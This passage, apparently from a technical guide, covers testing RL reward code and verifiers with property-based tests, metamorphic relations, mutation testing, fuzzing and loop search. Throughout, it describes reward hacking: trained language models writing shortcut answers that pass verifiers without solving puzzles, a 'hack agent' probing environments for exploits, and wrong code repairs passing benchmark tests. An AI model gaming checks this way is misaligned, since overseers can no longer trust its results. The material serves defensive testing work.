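| Finite and within ±1 | pass | pass |
| Same reward on the mirrored grid | pass | pass |
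| Moving nearer the exit never earns less | pass | pass |
| No profitable loop | fail (+0.10) | pass (−0.10) |
| Finishing beats stalling | fail (0.2 against 4.6) | pass (0.2 against −4.8) |

The repaired code records whether it has given the bonus, and the tester must include that record in the state to get the right result. Otherwise, the first pick-up and drop seem to return the robot to its starting state with a gain of 0.10, although the robot can do this only once.

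After the repair, the code passes every general property in the catalogue but still gives the exit reward to a robot without the key. The general properties don't catch this error because leaving without the key is neither a loop nor a stall. To catch it, the tester would have to add a task-specific property requiring that a robot earn the exit reward only if it is carrying the key.

Potential-based shaping also leaves the misreading in place, because it preserves the ranking given by a reward that describes the wrong task. If the potential is 0.2 while the robot holds the key and 0 otherwise, including at the end, the intended route earns 0, walking straight out earns 0.5 and juggling earns −5.0, the same as with no bonus.

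A mistake in the shaping can help by accident. Suppose the potential for holding the key is 0.6 and the programmer forgets to set it to zero at the end of the episode. The intended route then earns 0.6, which beats the 0.5 for walking out, and a robot that drops the key on the way loses the 0.6. On this grid the robot would deliver the key, because the leftover term rewards ending the episode with the key in hand. The shaping check would correctly report a fault in F, but the more serious fault is in r.

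### Metamorphic relations

The mirror property compares two outputs of the reward code, so the tester doesn't need to know what either of them should be. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation: if two inputs are related in one way, the two outputs must be related in another. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, write it for a program P as

r_in(x, y) ⇒ r_out(P(x), P(y))

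*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A program that computes factorials should return n + 1 times as much for n + 1 as for n. A rotated picture of a cat should still count as a picture of a cat, even though hardly anyone could fully define what a cat looks like in a photograph. Both papers are about trained policies, but the same method works when P is reward code.

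For verifiers, many useful relations concern formatting. For example, an extra space around a correct answer should not change the verdict. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited answer verifiers with a suite of such transformations and found that reliability varied by 41 points across widely used implementations. Most of the variation came from whitespace rather than errors in parsing the mathematics. The paper also found at least one repeatable false positive that depended on the size of the number in the answer.

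A more demanding relation can catch answers that evade the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a language model sees descriptions of trains and must write the shortest logical rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains. Suppose train0 has a red car and heads east, while train1 has a blue car and heads west. A correct answer is that a train heads east if it has a red car. A model could also write "train0 heads east, train1 heads west", which labels every train correctly but isn't a general rule. A verifier that only checks the labels would accept both.

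Their method, isomorphic perturbation testing, runs the same answer a second time on a copy of the puzzle with new names. Train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, while the colours and other attributes stay as they were. If V(h, T) is the verdict on answer h for puzzle T, and ρ renames the objects, the property is

V(h, ρ(T)) = V(h, T)

The red-car rule still works after the renaming, but the list uses train names that no longer exist. Helff and colleagues call an answer a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. They gave each model one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles, which were divided into four tiers of difficulty.

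| Model | Hardest tier solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 2% | 0 |

Over 90% of the shortcuts came in the harder half of the puzzles. Some were plain lists, and others looked like rules, for example that a train heads east if it has car0_1 or any of several other cars identified by name.

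Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with reinforcement learning against verifiers, since none of the other models they tested produced any. The comparison between models only partly supports this, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models trained this way produced no shortcuts. The pair of OLMo 32B models is stronger evidence, because version 3.1 had the same kind of training for longer and began to produce shortcuts.

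Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, identically except that one was rewarded by the ordinary verifier and the other by the renaming verifier. In the first run, the scores from the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary score kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. This is one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle with a fairly small model, but it shows that a model can learn during training to exploit a verifier that fails a simple property.

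A tester could have found that failure before the first training step by giving the ordinary verifier a single list of trains as an answer, then renaming the trains. The test needs such an answer because, if every test answer is a genuine rule, the ordinary verifier gives the same verdict before and after the renaming, and the property seems to hold.

### A test harness for reinforcement learning programs

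Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues built the most complete set of property tests of this kind in *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (ICFP 2023). The tests cover the whole learning program, including the reward function, the simulated environment and the learning algorithm. Ghaffari's thesis, *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (2024), includes the paper and describes the tests in detail.

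Some properties apply to any task. For example, an episode must not begin in a final state, and an episodic task must end within a set time even if the agent acts at random. One test repeats the learning update many times and checks that no estimate of future reward becomes too large for the computer to represent. Such an overflow may result from an error in the algorithm or from excessive rewards.

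Others belong to one task. In the harness's main example, a car must brake before it hits an obstacle. Its reward is −100 for a crash, and otherwise a penalty that grows with the force of braking. Two properties concern the reward:

- At the same speed, and with the same braking, a car further from the obstacle never earns less.
- At the same position, and with the same braking, a slower car never earns less.

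The developers used mutation testing to measure how well the tests find faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition, and counts how many fail at least one test. The tests caught at least 90% of the altered copies for six of the eight example tasks. With only the six properties that apply to any task, the tests caught more than 48% for every task except the largest, a pumping station for drinking water. The extra effort was small, since the generators for all the examples took 68 lines of code.

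These figures are limited evidence about reward code. The general tests mostly caught faults in the functions that simplify the state or decide whether an episode is over. The mutation tool also couldn't swap arithmetic operators in the example tasks, so none of the altered copies had a plus sign in place of a minus in the reward formula. Small random changes to a program resemble bugs, so the figures don't measure how well the tests catch bad incentives or misreadings.

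Even so, the developers' experience suggests that simple properties are worth writing. Bugs in their first version of the physics led them to write three properties of the car's motion, including that braking can't push a stopped car. They also argue that the task definition needs testing more than the algorithm does, because many people run and debug the same algorithms but each new task has a new definition. The same argument applies to generated reward code, which is also new for each task.

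### Properties that are too weak or false

Gross and colleagues point out that satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and that many relations are too trivial to reveal faults. The second braking property is trivial because the car's reward doesn't depend on its speed. Two cars that differ only in speed always earn the same, so "never earns less" holds automatically. A reward that returned 0 for every step would pass both braking properties and the first four properties in the catalogue. It would fail only the last, because finishing would earn no more than stalling.

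The renaming property also fails to rule out every rule that just lists the trains. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full set of colours and lengths instead of by name. If no westbound train matched any of those descriptions, this list would pass the renaming check, because renaming doesn't change the attributes. It would be no more general than the list of names.

Planting defects, as Chen did with τ-bench, also shows whether a property is too weak. A function that returns a constant is an easy defect to start with.

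A plausible property can also be false for the task. Mirroring a road puts the cars on the wrong side, so a driving reward should change. Renaming the trains must change the verdict if the question is which train heads east. The loop property is wrong for tasks with no end point, such as keeping a pole balanced or walking forward for as long as possible, because the robot should earn a reward for repeating the same motion.

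The progress property in the table for the key-and-exit code is false too. It requires that moving nearer the exit never earns less than moving away, but a robot without the key may need to move away from the exit to fetch it. A good reward that gave a little extra for each step towards the key would fail this test. The faulty code passes because the property rests on the same misreading, that the task is to reach the exit. A tester who trusted the property would remove the extra reward for moving towards the key to make the test pass.

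## Generating the states on which to test

A property check can reveal a fault only on the inputs it tries. A program can try every possible step on the key-and-exit grid, but a simulated robot arm has far too many states for that, so the tester has to sample them. The sampling method determines which faults the tests can find and how many of the failures are false alarms about states that never occur.

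### How a property-based testing tool works

Claessen and Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis does the same job for Python, and the inputs it picks include edge cases such as zero or an empty list. Small generators combine into larger ones, so a generator of squares and a generator of true-or-false values give a generator of states:

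```python
states = st.builds(State, st.sampled_from(SQUARES), st.booleans())
```

When an input fails the check, the tool shrinks it. It runs the check on simpler versions of the input, with smaller numbers or fewer items, and keeps any version that still fails. It stops when no simpler version it tries fails. Shrinking helps because a person has to work out what is wrong from the failing input, which is much easier with three actions than with fifty.

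A generator that picks the state and the next state independently will mostly produce pairs that can't occur. On a 10-by-10 grid, a robot that is either carrying an object or not has 200 possible states, which gives 40,000 pairs of a state and a next state. The robot has at most five possible actions in any state (four moves, and either a pick-up or a drop), so at most 1,000 of those pairs, or one in forty, can occur. The test harness in Ghaffari's thesis avoids this problem by generating a state and an action, then using the simulator to produce the next state.

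The range of generated values matters too. For the braking car, the harness's default generator picks a position between 0 and the largest number the computer can store, about 10³⁰⁸. The obstacle is at position 10, so if the picks are spread evenly, practically every generated car has already crashed and earns −100. A test that checks that a car further from the obstacle never earns less would then almost always compare −100 with −100 and pass. For at least one test of the car's motion, the developers replaced the default with positions and speeds between 0 and 10.

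### Generating sequences of actions

No test of a single step can find the repeated bonus in the key-and-exit code. The function receives the states before and after the step, and these are the same for the first pick-up as for the forty-eighth. It returns 0.15 each time, which is correct only for the first, so a test has to track what happened earlier in the episode.

*Rule Based Stateful Testing*, an article from Hypothesis, recommends ordinary generators for code that is a direct function of its data, and generated programs for objects that change with use. The faulty reward code is a direct function of two states, but training maximises the sum of rewards over an episode, so the tester should test whole episodes.

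Hypothesis' *Stateful tests* explains how to generate states by running random sequences of actions. The tester writes each action as a rule, with a precondition for when the action is possible. The tool runs the rules in random order and checks an invariant after each one. Here the invariant is that, before the robot reaches the exit, the code gives at most one bonus of 0.2 on top of the step penalties.

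```python
class KeyTask(RuleBasedStateMachine):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.state, self.key = State(KEY, False), KEY  # start at the key
        self.bonus = 0.0

    def go(self, new):
        self.bonus += reward(self.state, new) + 0.05   # add back step cost
        self.state = new

    @precondition(lambda self: not self.state.has_key
                  and self.state.position == self.key)
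    @rule()
    def pick_up(self):
        self.go(State(self.state.position, True))

    @precondition(lambda self: self.state.has_key)
    @rule()
    def drop(self):
        self.key = self.state.position
        self.go(State(self.state.position, False))

    @rule(way=st.sampled_from("NSEW"))
    def move(self, way):
        square = neighbour(self.state.position, way)   # same square at a wall
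        if square != EXIT:                             # exit ends the episode
            self.go(State(square, self.state.has_key))

    @invariant()
    def at_most_one_bonus(self):
        assert self.bonus <= 0.2 + 1e-9

TestKeyTask = KeyTask.TestCase
```

The first failing run may contain dozens of moves. After shrinking, the tool prints a short program that reproduces the failure:

```python
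state = KeyTask()
state.pick_up()
state.drop()
state.pick_up()
state.teardown()
```

Two actions can collect only one bonus, so no shorter sequence breaks this invariant. A counterexample to the loop property would shrink further, to a pick-up and a drop, because that pair already forms a loop that gains reward. To run the same test on the repaired code, the tester must clear the record of the awarded bonus in `__init__`, because otherwise the test could almost never fail after the first run.

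### Where test states come from

Most research on this question concerns the testing of trained policies, but reward code needs the same supply of states.

| Source | Cost | What it tends to miss | Impossible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | Almost nothing | Narrow conditions | Very common |
| Random policy | Simulator time | States that take many right moves to reach | None |
| Old or expert policies | Recordings | Behaviour those policies had no reason to try | None, if the simulator is unchanged |
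| Altered demonstrations | One good run, plus replays | States far from the demonstrated route | None if the simulator replays the altered actions |
| Simulator resets | Access to the simulator's internals | Situations nobody thought to set up | Occasional, and up to the tester's care |
| Coverage-guided changes | Many quick runs | Faults that execute no new code | Common without a filter |
| Language model | Tokens and a person's review | Whatever the model doesn't think of | Some |

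A random policy produces only states that can really occur, but it rarely reaches those far from the start. Suppose it starts from the usual square, four moves from the key, and chooses evenly among four directions, pick-up and drop. If only one route is that short, the chance that it walks straight to the key, picks it up, drops it and picks it up again is 1 in 6⁷, or about 1 in 280,000. It can also complete this sequence later, after wandering, but most runs will not. The test above starts the robot at the key and offers only the actions that are possible. If the tool chose evenly among the rules that apply, one run in eight would begin with the failing sequence.

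Policies trained to find failures find more of them than random ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), a case study with a mobile robot, the better of two learned testers found more collision states than random sampling in 24 of 27 configurations. However, training the tester also required reward code, and that code had an exploit. In one case, the simulated person meant to cause a collision learned to step close to the robot for a high reward, step back so that the robot would start again, and repeat this until time ran out.

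A single good demonstration gives the tester states far into the task. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) first searches for a run that solves the task, then mutates it into a varied set of runs that earn high rewards and cover much of the state space. The initial search also yields boundary states, which are close to failure. These would be useful for checking whether a penalty starts where it should. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) point out that the search can take a lot of computation and may find no boundary states.

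Altering the actions of a demonstration and replaying them is safer than editing the recorded states, because the simulator produces every state in the replay. If a tester inserts two random actions into the key-and-exit route while the robot is holding the key, only 36 pairs are possible, and one of them is drop, then pick up. Mazouni and colleagues describe an alternative that uses genetic search to recombine pieces of recorded episodes without the simulator. This avoids running the policy, but someone then has to check that the resulting episodes could really happen.

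If a tester can reset the simulator to a chosen state, the robot doesn't have to walk to the key first, but Gross and colleagues note that most environment interfaces don't allow this. Their tool, Gimitest, wraps the simulator's reset function so that a tester can set, for example, a spaceship's altitude and fuel. It can also pass the environment's source code to GPT-4, which picks out parameters such as gravity or the mass of a cart and proposes test cases with different values. A reset can easily create an impossible state, such as one where the robot holds the key while a second copy lies on the floor.

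Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps a pool of inputs, makes small changes to them, and saves a changed input if it executes code that no earlier input reached. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes CovRL-Fuzz, a fuzzer that gets more reward for reaching rarely covered code and loses reward for invalid inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzing suits large programs with many branches, and reward code is rarely like that. In the key-and-exit code, a second pick-up runs the same lines as the first, so the fuzzer would not save an input that only adds a second pick-up.

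What happened in the episode is a better guide for reward code. Mazouni and colleagues divide behaviours into a grid and keep the best example for each cell. They report finding more varied faults than a specialised testing tool did, without extra testing. For the key-and-exit task, the cells could be defined by the number of pick-ups and whether the robot delivered the key. A run with two pick-ups would then fill a new cell, so it would be worth saving.

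Language models can propose both the inputs and the properties. The agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) reads Python code, writes and runs tests for it, and decides whether each failure is a real bug. According to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), the agent reported 984 likely bugs in 933 modules. The researchers reviewed 50 of these and judged 28 to be real. They drew the 50 from the 80% that a language model ranked highest, so the share among all 984 may well be lower. The modules came from general software packages, so the figures are only a rough guide for reward functions. When the agent judges a failure to be a false alarm, it revises the test, its property or its generator. A person should review those revisions, since narrowing the generator can easily hide a real fault.

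### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose a fault shows up on a fraction p of the inputs that a generator produces. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each random test has probability p of exposing a fault, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, this is 37% after 1,000 tests and 5% after 3,000. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of finding a fault takes about 3/p tests. Hypothesis runs 100 sequences of up to 50 steps by default, and 100 tests would miss a fault with p = 0.001 90% of the time. Reward functions are usually fast enough for a tester to raise that default a thousandfold.

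Changing the generator often helps more than running more tests. When runs start at the key, p = 1/8, and the chance of missing the repeated bonus in 100 runs is about two in a million. With p = 1/280,000, that chance is over 99.9%. The formula assumes that tests are independent, but neighbouring states in an episode are not. Ten runs of 100 steps give 1,000 states, but if all ten runs stay in the same corner of the grid, they check far less than 1,000 independent tests would.

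The probability p that a generated state triggers the fault depends on the generator. Training moves the policy towards whatever earns reward, so a long series of passes is weak evidence of how often training will trigger the fault.

When a region is very small, a solver can sometimes compute an input inside it directly. Ghaffari runs the simulator's step and reward functions with symbols in place of numbers (symbolic execution). This gives the condition for each path through the code, and a solver can then find a concrete state that meets it. For a simple maze, these conditions divided the states into 33 regions whether the grid was 10 by 10 or 1,000 by 1,000, so 33 states, one from each region, could cover a million squares. For the braking car, some regions were narrow strips that random values would rarely hit. Ghaffari used the method to improve training, but the same states would serve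 as tests. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branches, which is less of a problem for a short reward function than for a physics simulator.

### Planting faults to measure a test suite

A test suite that passes may be thorough or may check almost nothing. Mutation testing helps distinguish the two by planting small faults in copies of the code and running the suite on each copy. The mutation score is the share of valid faulty copies that make at least one test fail.

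The key-and-exit code with the one-time bonus passes tests that check that it runs, that it returns a number in range, that the first pick-up earns 0.15, and that delivering the key earns more than either wandering or juggling.

| Planted fault | Do the tests notice? |
|---|---|
| Step cost of +0.05 instead of −0.05 | yes, the first pick-up earns 0.25 |
| Bonus of 2.0 instead of 0.2 | yes, the first pick-up earns 1.95 |
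| Line that records the paid bonus deleted | yes, but only in the juggling test |
| Exit reward deleted | no |
| Condition `not state.has_key` deleted | no |

The tests still pass when the exit reward is missing, because the intended route then earns −0.8, which is more than the −5.0 for wandering or the −4.8 for juggling. A test that the last step of the route earns 0.95 would detect the missing reward.

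No test on a real episode could catch the last fault in the table. The robot always starts without the key, so it first holds the key when it picks the key up, and the code records that the bonus has been given and doesn't give it again. Testers call a faulty copy that behaves like the original an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score, which here is 3 out of 4. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) warns that copies that don't compile and duplicates of the original program can also bias the score.

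Low scores can result from problems with the generator. In the harness that Ghaffari describes, the tests missed 16 of 59 valid faults in the pumping-station example and 7 of 31 in a task where a car must climb a hill. Across the examples, the tests often missed faults because the generators produced too few extreme values.

Line coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, is a much weaker measure. One run along the intended route executes every line of the original key-and-exit code, so coverage is 100% while both faults remain. Coverage would still be 100% if the test never checked the result.

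Evidence from ordinary software is more mixed. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls mutation analysis the stronger criterion and cites work in which tests that catch more planted faults also tend to catch more real ones. But Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, report that for tests written by people, this correlation largely disappeared when researchers compared suites of equal size. They then had 11 language models write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, those whose tests covered more branches also caught more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, and mutation score was an equally good predictor. Among suites from the same model, both measures predicted bug detection only weakly.

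Zhao and colleagues found that when the models saw the buggy code, coverage gave almost no indication of whether the tests caught the bug. They could not use mutation testing in that setting because it requires a suite that passes on the original program, which excludes the tests that expose the bug. The same problem applies to new reward code, since nobody yet knows whether it is correct. In the example above with five planted faults, the tester had to omit the test for leaving without the key to get a passing suite, and only that test reveals the misreading.

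A test based on the misreading can even raise the score. Suppose the tester adds a test asserting that a robot without the key earns 0.95 for reaching the exit. The suite now catches the deleted exit reward, and its score rises to 4 out of 4. If a tool then added `and next_state.has_key` to the exit condition, the suite would reject that copy too, although it is the correct program.

Mutation testing is more useful for finding gaps in a suite whose expected results someone has already checked against the task. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) uses a language model to list two or three valid kinds of input that the existing tests omit, and to plant a fault that only those inputs would reveal. If a key-and-exit suite tests only the intended route and wandering, one omitted input is picking up the key a second time. A natural fault to plant would be deleting the line that records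 that the bonus has been given.

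## Searching for inputs that are paid but wrong

Random generation picks inputs without regard to their reward. Training favours the inputs with the highest reward, so a tester can also search for high-reward inputs and check whether they are correct.

For a verifier, let V(x) be 1 if the verifier accepts x, and let C(x) be 1 if an independent check finds x correct. The tester wants an x for which

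V(x) = 1 and C(x) = 0

For reward code that pays at every step, the tester looks for the wrong run with the highest return,

maximise G(τ) subject to C(τ) = 0

and compares it with the return of a correct run. If the wrong run earns more, training has a reason to prefer it. On the key-and-exit task, C can be "the robot reached the exit with the key". The best wrong run is then the juggling robot, which earns 4.6 against 0.2 for the intended route. With the one-time bonus, the best wrong run is walking straight out, which earns 0.5.

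### The independent check

The hard part is writing the check, C. If a check were fast and right about every input, it could replace the reward code. Real checks are slower than the reward code, cover only some inputs, or make mistakes of their own.

The correctness check C can also misread the task in the same way as the reward code. If C tests only whether the robot reached the exit, the search still finds the juggling robot. Once the bonus is fixed, the search finds nothing, even though the code still rewards a robot that leaves without the key, because C counts that as correct.

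One reliable way to get an input that is known to be wrong is to corrupt a correct answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* changes the meaning of a stored answer, for example by adding 1 to it. Any verifier that accepts the result has produced a false positive, and nobody has to label the answers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) alters reference solutions to software tasks. Some of the altered solutions are still correct, so the search also finds tests that are too strict.

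*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) planted faults in runs on two benchmarks for language-model agents and used a separate check of the stored data to decide which results were wrong. AppWorld's tests accepted duplicate changes to the data in some tasks, and WorkArena's verifier could lose the record that a field had changed. Planted omissions and incorrect values produced no confirmed false positives. The search used the verifiers as shipped, so the faults it found were real, but they all involved runs that did something extra.

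A second verifier can also serve as C. Software testers call this differential testing. They run two programs on the same input and examine the cases where the programs disagree. At least one program must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a model that put two correct lists of numbers in separate boxes. One of three rule-based checkers accepted the answer and the other two rejected it.

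Such disagreements can be common. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers given to both. All the rewrites were correct, so the configuration that rejected an answer was always wrong. A tester who trusted the rejections would have wrongly reported thousands of false positives.

A larger test suite has the same problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, with an extended suite that raises the number of tests per exercise from about 3 to about 105. During one set of training runs, the original tests rewarded 2,821 solutions that the extended suite rejected. Zhang could confirm only 48% of them as wrong.

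Language models make poor judges for this purpose because they tend to accept too many wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a model judge with a rule-based checker on 500 mathematics problems. The judge wrongly accepted 168 answers and wrongly rejected 81, while the checker wrongly accepted none and wrongly rejected 52. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than expected. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a result in which nine leading models were worth about two independent votes.

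A person who understands the task is often the best check, but is slow. The search can call the reward code thousands of times and leave only the few highest-scoring inputs for a person to judge.

### Random fuzzing

The simplest search generates inputs at random, or makes random changes to correct ones, and saves any that are wrong but still rewarded. This is practical when a call to the reward code takes milliseconds, but slow when each call has to set up a software project and run its whole test suite.

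The range of the inputs also matters. *Where the Verifier Fails* tested each of four verifiers on 1,287 answers that were off by one. One verifier accepted 16% of them: every answer where the stored number was 10,000 or more, and none where it was smaller. A fuzzer that used only three-digit answers would have found none of these errors.

For software tasks, deliberately broken solutions expose many gaps in the tests. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, kept 1,688 wrong solutions after a review by language models and experts. The original tests for the new features rejected only 61% of them. Adding about 750 tests raised this to 96%, partly because the broken solutions had shown where tests were missing. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) partly avoids this problem of writing tests for known cases by hiding the broken code from the test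 writer. When a wrong solution passes, the writer learns only which requirement it violates, when the fault appears and what the wrong behaviour is. The first versions of its test suites missed 271 of 1,307 wrong solutions.

Planted mistakes may also differ from those a trained model would make. *GameEngineBench* (2026) notes this about its own planted mistakes, so it also examines real submissions from coding agents. Of 493 submissions that passed all the shallower tests, 209 failed at least one test of the whole running game.

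### Evolutionary and template search

An evolutionary search builds on its earlier successes. It keeps the best-paid wrong inputs, makes small changes to them, scores the results and repeats.

The search can start from the key-and-exit run in which the robot fetches the key but drops it just before leaving. This run fails the task and earns only 0.15 over 21 steps. The search repeatedly inserts two random actions at a random point and keeps the new run if it earns more and still fails to deliver the key. About one attempt in 45 adds an extra pick-up and drop, which raises the return by 0.10. After 39 such improvements, the run lasts 99 steps and earns 4.05, about 20 times as much as the intended route. Reaching that return takes about 1,500 attempts on average, or a few seconds of computing.

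The search would get stuck if it inserted only one action at a time, because an extra drop lowers the total reward by 0.05 and the gain comes only with the pick-up that follows. A search can avoid this by making larger changes or by sometimes keeping a run with a slightly lower total reward.

Verifiers that return only 0 or 1 give an evolutionary search less guidance, because a nearly accepted answer scores the same as one that is far from accepted. A common remedy is template search, which starts from patterns of plausible wrong answers, such as an answer that contradicts itself, and then varies the ones that receive reward.

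Repeated attempts also help find wrong solutions that real verifiers accept. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. One attempt found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 18.4% of the sampled tasks, and repeated attempts raised this to 28.5%. A language model can also do the searching, like the "hack agent" in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that probes training environments for exploits.

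### Finding profitable loops

If a task has few enough states, a program can check whether any loop that returns to the same state has a total reward above zero. It treats the task as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each action, and gives each arrow a weight equal to minus its reward. It then uses the Bellman-Ford algorithm to check for loops with a negative total weight.

The algorithm stores a number d(v) for each state v, the lowest cost of any path to v found so far. It starts with 0 for the starting state and infinity for the rest. Then it goes through all the arrows. For an arrow from u to v with cost w, it applies the rule

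if d(u) + w < d(v), set d(v) = d(u) + w and record u as the state before v

A pass goes through every arrow once. If no loop has a negative total weight, the lowest-weight path to a state never needs to visit any state twice. In a graph with n states, such a path has at most n − 1 arrows, so the numbers stop changing after n − 1 passes. If any number still falls in pass n, there is a loop with negative total weight, and following the recorded states backward leads to it.

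Three states are enough to show this in the faulty key-and-exit code. The robot is one square from the key, on the key's square without holding it, or on that square holding it. Moving between the two squares without the key has a cost of 0.05, as does dropping the key. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0.15, so its cost is −0.15.

| Pass | One square away | On the key's square | Holding the key |
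|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

With three states, the numbers should settle after two passes, but all three fall again on the third. The records for the last two states point to each other, so the loop is picking up the key and dropping it, which gains 0.10 each time.

In the repaired code, the state records whether the bonus has been paid. This record can change from "unpaid" to "paid" but never back, so no loop can include the bonus, and the algorithm finds nothing.

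This search is practical for small grids. On a 10-by-10 grid, the robot can be on any of 100 squares, and the key can be on any square or in the robot's hand. That gives 10,100 states and at most about 50,000 arrows. The worst case is then about 510 million applications of the rule, which a fast program can do in seconds. A second movable object would multiply the states by about 100 and the worst case by at least 10,000. For a robot arm, the tester would have to group similar positions into one state, and the search might then report a loop between positions that only look the same.

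Loops matter most when episodes are long. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats tasks with finitely many states and no randomness as graphs of this kind. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state must end up in a loop there, and the best long-run policy ends up in the loop with the highest average reward per step. If episodes have a time limit, the tester should also work out how soon the loop overtakes the intended behaviour. The juggling robot's total reward is −0.05 after its first pick-up at step 5. Three more rounds bring it to 0.25 by step 11, already more than the intended route earns in 20 steps.

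For rewards based on a single measure of progress, a short proof can replace most of the search. *ViStep-RL* (2026) considers a reward F(φ, ψ) for moving from progress φ to progress ψ, where both lie between 0 and 1. It proves that every loop earns exactly zero if and only if

F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ)

for some function h. This is potential-based shaping without discounting, so the terms cancel around any loop. For the other direction, let h(x) = F(0, x) and suppose every loop earns zero:

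- The loop 0 → 0 gives F(0, 0) = 0.
- The loop 0 → x → 0 gives F(x, 0) = −h(x).
- The loop 0 → φ → ψ → 0 gives h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ) = 0, which is the required form.

The proof uses only loops of up to three steps that pass through zero progress, so a tester can check these instead of all possible loops, as long as the reward depends only on the two progress values. Rewarding the robot with its current progress at every step fails this check, because the loop 0 → 0.5 → 0 gives a total reward of 0.5. The condition is stricter than a tester needs, since a loop that loses reward does no harm.

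### Solving for a counterexample

A constraint solver takes a list of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that there are none, though it may run out of time before doing either. If the reward code is short arithmetic, the tester can write it as conditions and add the condition that the answer is wrong.

The verifier that accepted answers off by one makes a good example. It allowed a difference of up to 0.01% of the stored answer. For positive whole numbers, the search takes two lines with the solver Z3:

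```python
g, a = Ints("g a")                       # stored answer, submitted answer
solve(g > 0, a > g, 10_000 * (a - g) <= g)
```

The last condition is the tolerance rule, multiplied by 10,000 to avoid fractions. The smallest solution is a stored answer of 10,000 and a submitted answer of 10,001. If the tester adds `g < 10_000`, the solver reports that no solution exists, which proves that the rule is safe from this error for smaller numbers. Random fuzzing could not prove that for all pairs.

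A solver can also find the best-paid wrong answer under a formula with several parts. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains a language model to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims. A counterexample must satisfy all the claim's hypotheses and make its conclusion false. Without the penalties for giving up or writing something unreadable, the reward is

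r = 0.25 × (share of hypotheses satisfied) + 0.65 × (conclusion false) + 0.10 × (format correct)

Take the claim that every prime number is odd.

| Answer | Prime? | Conclusion false? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| 3 | yes | no | 0.35 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.75 |

The paper proves that an answer like 3, which satisfies the hypotheses but doesn't make the conclusion false, always earns less than one that does make it false. A search for the wrong answer with the highest reward would therefore return one like 4, which isn't a counterexample but earns three-quarters of what the correct answer, 2, earns. The paper also tests a simpler reward that gives 1 for making the conclusion false and nothing for satisfying the hypotheses. If that part of the code checks only the conclusion, 4 earns as much as 2.

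Solvers work well on sums, comparisons and a few if-statements, but often do poorly on unknowns multiplied together, trigonometry and long loops. If the reward code calls a physics simulator or a text parser, the tester has to replace that call with a formula, and the result is only as accurate as the formula. Fuzzing takes less effort for most verifiers of written answers.

### Ray's study of verifier fuzzing

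*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) most directly tests this kind of search on verifiers. It covers verifiers for mathematics answers, code and tool calls (the structured requests through which a language model uses other software). For each type, Ray wrote a loose verifier with common bugs and a strict one without them. The loose mathematics verifier, for example, accepted an answer even if the right number appeared in the wrong place. The loose code verifier relied on a few visible tests and on printed output, and the loose tool-call verifier checked that the required fields were present but not what they contained.

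A program then generated completions, the answers a model might write, by making particular kinds of change. Each was labeled correct or incorrect based on how it was made. Both verifiers judged every completion, and Ray repeated this with ten random samples.

| Type | Wrong completions per sample | Loose verifier's false-positive rate | Strict verifier's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 of 200 | 0.832 | 0 |
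| Tool calls | 500 of 500 | 0.869 | 0 |
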